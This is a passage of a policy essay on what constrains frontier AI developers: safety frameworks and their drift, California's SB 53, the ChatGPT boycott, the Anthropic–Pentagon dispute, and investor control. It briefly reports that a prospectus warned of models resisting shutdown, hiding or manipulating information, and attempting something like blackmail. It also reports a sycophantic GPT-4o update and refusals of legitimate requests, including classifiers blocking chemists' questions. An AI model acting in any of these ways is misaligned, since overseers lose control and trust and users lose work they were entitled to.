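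The Midas Project campaigns against these companies, so it has a reason to look for breaches, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which anyone can check. Its method also finds breaches of precise promises more easily than breaches of vague ones, since a company that promises only what it "may" do can hardly break its word. xAI's framework was among the weaker ones in the SaferAI scores, yet the project could fault the company on one clear number in it.

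### Normalisation of deviance

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains how standards can slip without anyone acting in bad faith. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then engineers had to prove that it was unsafe.

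A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle programme completed 24 flights without a disaster before losing Challenger on the 25th. A spacecraft with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would have about a 38% chance of completing that many safely.

Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that encourage this kind of drift: pressure to deliver, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that do not reach the people in charge, and overseers who lose their independence. They find each condition in a past disaster and all four at AI companies. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI developers similarly run most of the tests used to decide whether they may release a model.

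According to this argument, weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk can mislead a manager. If the manager's estimate of the risk falls after every release that goes well, the calculation will favour speed even though the danger has stayed the same or grown.

A small episode at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell when a company is lowering its safety standards. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the lapse had posed minimal risk, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, and a longer interval may have been safer, but a company that was lowering its standards would have taken the same steps.

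Barkett and colleagues concede they cannot yet distinguish drift from learning. They chose disasters that were well documented, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. AI companies also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

One proposal is to use the published revisions of safety frameworks to test whether companies are learning or their standards are drifting. Researchers would code each change as stricter or looser and compare its date with those of competitive events, such as a rival's release, and of new safety information, such as a test result or an accident. If companies are learning, revisions should follow the safety information, and thresholds should become better defined or stronger. If standards are drifting, wording should become more permissive around the time of competitive events, and clauses about rivals should become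 entrenched. Ideally, the coders would not know which company wrote a text or when.

Revisions made after an accident do little to show which explanation is right, because both predict stricter rules then. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and from there to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

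Revisions in quieter periods are more informative. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording in 2025 without giving a reason, and Anthropic cited competition for its 2026 revision. These changes fit drift better than learning, although Anthropic also cited what it had learned about the limits of its tests. But critics picked out these few prominent cases, and a proper study would cover every revision, even those nobody complained about.

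Former employees could provide a second kind of evidence. Several safety researchers have left frontier developers since 2024 and spoken publicly about their reasons. The case for drift would be stronger if people who worked in different places independently described the same erosion at the same time. But people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, so researchers would also need to hear from those who stayed.

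### Who judges

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the problem goes beyond any single revision, because AI companies themselves define what counts as safe, run the tests and interpret the results. In his view, publishing more documents cannot fix this, because no outside overseer has the authority to act on them. He assessed voluntary commitments against six requirements for legitimate authority and found that they failed four: democratic authorisation, accountability to an independent body, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and a backup if a company's own controls break down.

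Rost also concedes that the companies had invested more in safety than any law required, which is their best defence. They built testing programmes and set capability thresholds when they could legally have done neither. They deserve credit for this, but it does not answer his objection, because a company that spends a great deal on safety can still be the wrong judge of whether it has spent enough.

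He understates what publication can achieve. People could compare Grok Code Fast 1 with xAI's limit only because the company published both figures. His ratings are also one person's judgement, as he acknowledges. The outside evaluators who began work at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 have weakened the claim that nobody checks, but they can only report what they find and cannot stop a release.

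### From promise to legal duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

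People with different views of the companies' frameworks agree that the frameworks shaped the law. Anthropic counts SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice among the results of its policy, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three. Gallagher, a critic, explains that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. This influence is probably the best evidence that the voluntary stage was worthwhile. It gave legislators a working model and made it hard for companies to claim that writing a framework was impractical.

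But SB 53 also kept the main weakness of voluntary safety frameworks, which is that each company writes its own rules. The 1966 car safety law let a federal agency decide what every new car must have. SB 53 is closer to requiring each carmaker to publish its own seat belt policy and follow it. Gallagher objects that the law sets few minimum standards, provides no independent check on compliance and does not stop a company from weakening its framework later. The maximum fine of $1 million is also very small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much about every 40 minutes on computing for purposes other than serving paying customers.

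Legal force can make promises vaguer, because a detailed promise is easier to break. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its most detailed commitments. Gallagher calls the new document much thinner, since it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks and handle legal requirements elsewhere.

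Gallagher thinks someone other than the companies should write the standards. American accounting is a precedent. An expert non-profit body writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees it, and no company chooses the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and considers SB 53's flexibility a strength. This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but it does not show that each company should write its own standards.

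SB 53 may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress agreed, federal law would leave American developers free to decide whether to have a framework.

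## Customers, from individual users to the Pentagon

A developer that is free to weaken its safety framework may still keep it strong if customers would otherwise leave. Customers have this power only if they notice that the developer is less cautious than its rivals, care enough to act, and have an alternative.

Suppose a developer drops a precaution, half its customers hear about it, a fifth of those care enough to leave, and half of those find an acceptable alternative. The developer then loses 5% of its customers. If only one customer in twenty hears about it, the developer loses 0.5%.

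Customers also want different things. In early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing certain terms, and some American consumers punished OpenAI for accepting them.

### How hard it is to leave a chatbot

Most people who use an AI assistant have tried more than one. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two in the past six months, and concluded that switching is very easy. But they recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and most of their respondents used AI every day. Zou's figures are more representative because she weighted her sample to resemble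 American AI users in general.

Trying a rival assistant is also easier than switching to it. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents, against 25% for Google's Gemini and 7% for Claude. An assistant stores past conversations, preferences and files, and a user who leaves has to start again. Rivals can make switching easier. When the boycott of ChatGPT began, Anthropic had recently added a way to import such memories into Claude.

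Leaving therefore costs users little money, but habit and their history with an assistant keep many from doing so. People who use several assistants can also protest by moving a few tasks to another one, though the developer may hardly notice. Only about a third of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had a paid plan, so most people who quit would cost the developer little revenue.

Many users do not know enough to choose the more careful company. Almost everyone in one survey worried about privacy, but knowing what a company did with their data was a better predictor of whether people protected themselves than how worried they were.

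### A contract that one company refused and another signed

The Pentagon was already using Claude widely when the dispute began. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's contract and the safeguards in its models ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed so that it could use Claude "for any lawful purpose".

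Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so even if it promised to stay within the law, it could use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

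According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the uses than about whether a supplier should be able to forbid them. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi called "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. He wrote that Anthropic was willing to continue under the existing contract, or to help with the transition if the Pentagon ended it.

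On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Under the terms set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon could use the models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI relied instead on controlling how the models ran. It would keep them in the cloud, off devices in the field that might guide an autonomous weapon, and run its own classifiers to check that nobody crossed its limits. These controls gave OpenAI a technical way to detect misuse, but the contract left much of the definition of misuse to existing law.

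### The boycott of ChatGPT

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 3 March. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of the reaction by the app-data company Sensor Tower. The table shows changes from the day before in the United States.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
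|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | +295% | Not given |
| One-star reviews, Saturday 28 February | +775% | Not given |

The rise in uninstalls, which made the most striking headline, is weak evidence of how many people left. Almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday (an increase of 295%), but Lee did not publish the number for either day. Saturday's total would be 39,500 if 10,000 people had deleted it on Friday, and 395,000 if 100,000 had. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT through its website.

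Daily user figures are more informative. ChatGPT's American audience fell by 13% on the Saturday, probably in part because many people use it for work. Compared with the previous week, it was down by only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

Claude's gains were large relative to its size. Its American downloads roughly doubled in two days, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, which suggests that for some people the move was more than a gesture. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so even the 12% rise in Claude's users on the Friday would equal about 0.2% of ChatGPT's.

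QuitGPT's organisers claimed more than 2.5 million supporters. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shared a post may never have used ChatGPT. Even if 2.5 million users had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

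### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March, three days after announcing the deal. The new text, reproduced in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

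The concession was real but narrow. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that is a by-product of other activity, and the clause protects only Americans. OpenAI announced no new limit on weapons. SA Observer reported that Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, gave the company some credit but said outsiders needed to see the whole contract to judge it with reasonable confidence.

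Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's staff, the press and users were all complaining at once, so the boycott was only one possible cause of the change. Lost revenue is an unlikely cause, because three days of cancellations could hardly have affected OpenAI's income. The bad publicity could easily have worried its managers in that time.

Research on earlier boycotts supports that reading. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). He found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and that coverage did more damage to companies whose reputations had already declined. King thinks boycotts usually have little effect on sales. Supporters may never have been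 customers, and customers who promise to leave often return.

King found his boycotts in newspapers, so his sample leaves out campaigns that nobody covered. Coverage may also partly reflect how serious a complaint is, and companies have more reason to settle serious complaints. Still, his work suggests that QuitGPT's organisers could have an effect with few cancellations as long as reporters wrote about them, and a nearly fourfold rise in uninstalls was easy to write about.

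There is little sign that the boycott did lasting harm to ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's estimates stop on 3 March, so they do not show how many people came back. In June, 86% of Zou's respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 34% had used Claude. She had no survey from before the boycott, so her figures rule out a mass departure but not a modest loss.

Claude's reputation was also fairly weak among people who did not use it. Only 41% of those who knew of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT among its non-users. Among Claude users, the figure was 76%. Four months after a dispute that brought front-page coverage of Anthropic's principles, people seemed to trust Claude mainly because they had used it.

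### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Two weeks before the boycott, other ChatGPT users had lost a campaign to make OpenAI less cautious. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, a May 2024 model with a warm conversational style. OpenAI had reasons to be uneasy about the model. The company withdrew an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and when it introduced GPT-5, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements.

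OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back. The company later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt and had preferred the older model's style. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse that decision.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from X. People valued the relationship they had built with the model, doubted its replacement was adequate and objected to how OpenAI made its decisions. They also complained about a feature that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI presented that feature as a safety measure.

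The posts don't show how many people felt this way, because one person can post hundreds of times and users who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. But they do show that general figures on switching can describe a particular group poorly. Many assistants can help with a spreadsheet, but these users wanted GPT-4o, which had no other supplier. They could not exit to anything they considered equivalent, so they relied on voice.

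Their complaints had some merit. A company can have good reasons to retire a product and still handle the retirement badly, and OpenAI removed the model in August without the notice it gave in February. But a developer that always did what dissatisfied customers asked would have kept a model it considered less safe than its replacement.

### What business buyers ask for

Businesses can compare suppliers more easily than individuals can, because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. A large company usually sends the developer a questionnaire asking where it stores data, who can read the data, which subcontractors handle it and how quickly the developer reports a security breach. Some buyers also require suppliers to carry insurance.

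Audit reports and certificates save customers and suppliers some of this work. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor describes a supplier's controls over customers' data and may test how well they worked over several months. The international standard ISO 27001 covers information security management. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management of AI. To be certified under it, a company must show that it assesses risks, makes named people responsible for them and checks its own work. The certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe, because the auditor examines how the company manages AI.

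Contracts for AI services commonly cover how long the developer keeps the customer's data, whether it may train models on that data, how reliably the service must run and who pays if someone sues.

Developers have responded quickly to such demands. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data from customers of its programming interface unless they opted in. That September, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over what its AI assistants produced. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises before the end of the year. All three conditions for customer pressure held here. Buyers could read the clause, they feared lawsuits, and they could take their business to a company that offered better protection.

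Data protection still affects what businesses buy. In its prospectus, Anthropic discussed data retention problems affecting one of its models, Fable. The blogger thezvi counts these problems among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter but does not estimate how much business it lost because of them.

Business customers also want a model to behave consistently over time. A company that has tested its software with one version of a model may have to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model. Wu points out that OpenAI removed the latest version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026 without offering a fixed copy that customers could keep using. A contract can require longer notice, but a small customer is unlikely to be able to negotiate that term.

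Many businesses protect themselves by using several suppliers. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, which found that most organisations used more than one model and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the ranking deserves some caution. A business that already has a second supplier can punish the first within days by moving its work to the second.

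### The Pentagon as a customer

Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can make other companies stop buying from a developer as well as stopping itself. When Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, he cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the one made under a military procurement law. She found that the Pentagon had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated its right to free speech, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation,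 made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

The majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused requests during a mission. The majority accepted this as a security risk even though Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

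Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. Almost any developer could influence its models in these ways, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic.

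Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that developers cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also objected that Hegseth announced his decision four days before the formal finding meant to justify it.

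Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

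The Pentagon had not softened its position either. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company's products were "definitely supply chain risks". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, which went further than the two limits Amodei had defended in February.

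But the Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude, and needed months to prepare for the kind of switch a consumer can make in an afternoon. It relied on Anthropic's models during the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

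Other public bodies were still buying from Anthropic. On 1 December, the company opened Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding security flaws, to public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier trial had counted at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not say how serious they were or how many had been fixed. Each team had to pass Anthropic's checks before it could use the model, a condition that a developer can set for its buyers when its product is scarce.

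Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though the company had a reason to make the damage look large in court. Its revenue still grew quickly. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus, and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon because it had so many other customers. A developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

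Anthropic's refusal may also have improved the terms of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Without it, few people would have known to ask whether that contract allowed the Pentagon to analyse purchased data. But the Pentagon still got the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had rejected, and every other developer saw how much refusing can harm a company.

### Who pays to protect other people

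Customers push developers towards reliability and data protection because they benefit directly from both. Zou asked people to choose between imaginary subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. On average, they would have paid $11.20 a month to stop company employees from reading those conversations, more than for any other feature she tested. They would pay more when the task was more sensitive.

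None of her plans protected anyone else, so the experiment cannot show what people would pay for that. A drug company gains almost nothing when a classifier stops a stranger from designing a dangerous virus, and it loses time when the same classifier blocks a legitimate question from one of its chemists. For such a buyer, a safeguard that protects the public can make the product worse. Awan and colleagues found that content filtering and false answers were the two most common frustrations across all the assistants in their survey. Grok's content policy attracted some of its users.

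The boycott of ChatGPT is a partial exception, since people gave up a product over harm it might do to others. But many of them were Americans objecting to surveillance of Americans, the group OpenAI's concession covered, so they may also have been worried about themselves.

Some buyers have other reasons to care about third parties. A school that gives pupils a chatbot will have to answer to parents if the chatbot harms a child. Public bodies can buy on behalf of everyone, and European officials and experts have drafted voluntary model contract clauses for them, which cover matters such as risk management and human oversight. A government can also use its purchases for purposes other than protecting third parties, as the Pentagon did, and as President Trump did in 2025 when he ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality.

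Large companies could likewise add safety criteria to their questionnaires, as the RAND researchers proposed. A bank can easily ask whether a developer lets outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities, but acting on the answer may put the bank at a considerable disadvantage. If it rejects the most capable model because the developer is careless about cyberattacks, it has to use a weaker one and, like the buyer of a cleaner car, gets little of the benefit. Criminals can still use the rejected model to attack the bank as long as the developer keeps its other customers.

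## Investors and insurers

An investor who sells shares in a developer usually takes no money away from it, unlike a customer who leaves, because the company was paid when it first issued the shares. Selling can still hurt the company if it lowers the price at which it can issue more shares. Investors can also put pressure on the company by keeping their shares and voting.

### Selling, or refusing to buy

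*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates how much pressure investors put on a company by selling its shares. Sellers have to attract buyers with a lower price, and a buyer who pays less for the same future profits expects a higher return. That expected return is the company's cost of capital, which is what it has to offer investors to raise money. When the cost of capital rises, some projects are no longer worth doing, and the company grows more slowly.

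The size of the effect depends on how much of the market's money belongs to investors who refuse the shares, how much of the market they refuse, and how closely the refused shares move with the rest. In a standard model of share prices, the cost of capital rises by

***P* × *w* × (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − *c*²)**

where *P* is the extra return that investors normally demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, *w* is the refused companies' part of the market, *s* is the part of all money that refuses them, and *c* is the correlation between the refused shares and the others. The formula assumes that the refused shares are as risky as the market as a whole.

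Suppose *P* is 5 percentage points, AI developers make up 10% of the market, investors with 10% of the money refuse to hold their shares, and the correlation is 0.8. The developers' cost of capital then rises by 0.02 percentage points. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its share sale in November 2026, so a boycott of that size would have cost it about $16 million a year, or roughly two hours' revenue. If AI shares swung twice as much as the market, the effect would be four times as large, but still less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the original example, investors with about 85% of the money would have to refuse to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

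The effect is small because other investors can easily buy the shares that some refuse to hold. If AI shares mostly rise and fall with other shares, an investor can hold more of them and less of something else without taking on much extra risk, so a small discount is enough to persuade them to buy.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the researchers' own summary of their work, concludes that socially conscious investing, at its current level, is too small to change what companies do. The researchers also examined market data, using an index tracked by the largest socially responsible index fund. They found no detectable difference in the cost of capital between companies that socially conscious investors shunned and other companies, according to *the dubious financial impact of impact investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022).

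In the model, no single investor is large enough to matter, but much of the money for frontier AI comes from a few large companies. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus put its total funding at $141.1 billion, including $30 billion from Google and $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom. Alphabet, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC then bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. With commitments that large, a refusal by two or three of these funders to invest would put pressure on the company, but, like Amazon, they earn more when developers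 train larger models.

### Voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares and boycotts with voting and negotiation. In its model, voting leads to the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about harm to other people. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither method generally achieves the best result.

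The earlier example of a developer that could test a model for two more months shows why slight concern for others can be enough. The testing would leave the company $60 million worse off and spare other people $5 billion of expected harm. A shareholder who owned one millionth of the company would lose $60. She would vote for the testing if she was willing to give up that much to prevent $5 billion of expected harm, and most people probably would be. If she sold her shares instead, her investments would be less diversified and she would have almost no effect on the company's decision.

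Voting gives investors limited influence over frontier AI developers. Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually only advisory, so management can ignore one that passes. Fund managers also cast many votes on behalf of savers, who may never learn how the managers voted. The bigger obstacle at the frontier developers is that ordinary shareholders do not hold a majority of the votes.

### Who controls the developers

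| Developer | Who has control | What other investors have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of votes on most matters; a trust that elects four of seven directors | 49.9% of votes on most matters |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board | Private shares, and whatever terms they negotiate |
| Google (Alphabet) | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A minority of votes |
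| Meta | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg | A minority of votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | A minority of votes |

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares have one. Someone who owned all the ten-vote shares and no others could outvote all other shareholders if those shares made up just over 9% of the two classes combined.

Meta is now strengthening this arrangement. In October 2026 it announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they held, which would let Zuckerberg sell or give away his new shares and keep all his votes. A shareholder has challenged the plan in a Delaware court. Cloudflare's founders are in the same court over a similar plan, but a lawyer writing in The Legal 500 expects Meta to do better. Zuckerberg already had control under Meta's charter, whereas Cloudflare's founders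 tried to add it seven years after their company went public.

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Legal 500 reports that a later draft, written before the company had sold any shares to the public, gave the founders a share with 50.1% of the votes. Outside investors still have influence when the founders are divided. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

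Even Anthropic's largest backers have few votes. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Lichtenberg reports that the company created a class of non-voting shares primarily for strategic partners like them. They have to use contracts for chips and computing to influence the company instead.

The trust is the body best placed to restrain the founders on safety. In November its four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers lend his view some support, though they can hire technical advisers.

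If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds the founders' share, the share expires after a transition period of 450 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could not replace all the directors at once. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, which is part of the reason Anthropic plans to use it.

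OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so to some extent they oversee themselves.

Investors can influence a company without having a vote. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, its largest investor, had no board seat and no say in the decision. But it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and within five days he was back as chief executive. Here, the investors used their influence against directors who had tried to restrain management.

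In the model by Broccardo and colleagues, the outcome depends on the typical investor's conscience. At companies that founders control, it depends on the conscience of one or a few people, who can ignore other shareholders whether they are worried or impatient. Founders also have more money at stake than the shareholder who would lose $60. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns a little under 2% of the company's outstanding shares, so the same tests would cost each of them about $1 million, at least until they give away most of their shares as they have pledged.

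### The share offerings

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion after its banks sold extra shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. It also increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million. The offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day.

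Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must balance their interests against a public purpose. Nobody can observe what the company would have been worth without that duty, but a larger sale at a higher price suggests that any discount was modest. Investors do not seem to object much to founder control either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal voting rights may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them.

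OpenAI is still private. Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He gave AI safety as the reason and described even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade as "unacceptable" (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). A private company avoids quarterly reporting and most shareholder lawsuits, which could make a long pause easier to defend, though it still has to satisfy its investors.

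In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that its models might show "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to resist shutdown, hide or manipulate information, and do something resembling blackmail. It had already published research on such behaviour, but a pension fund manager is more likely to read a prospectus than a technical report.

Investors cannot tell from a company's list of dangers how much it will spend to avoid them. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones, and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to play down that willingness.

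On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than the company's safety framework, which promises a delay only if certain conditions about rivals are met. But shareholders could not enforce Amodei's promise by vote.

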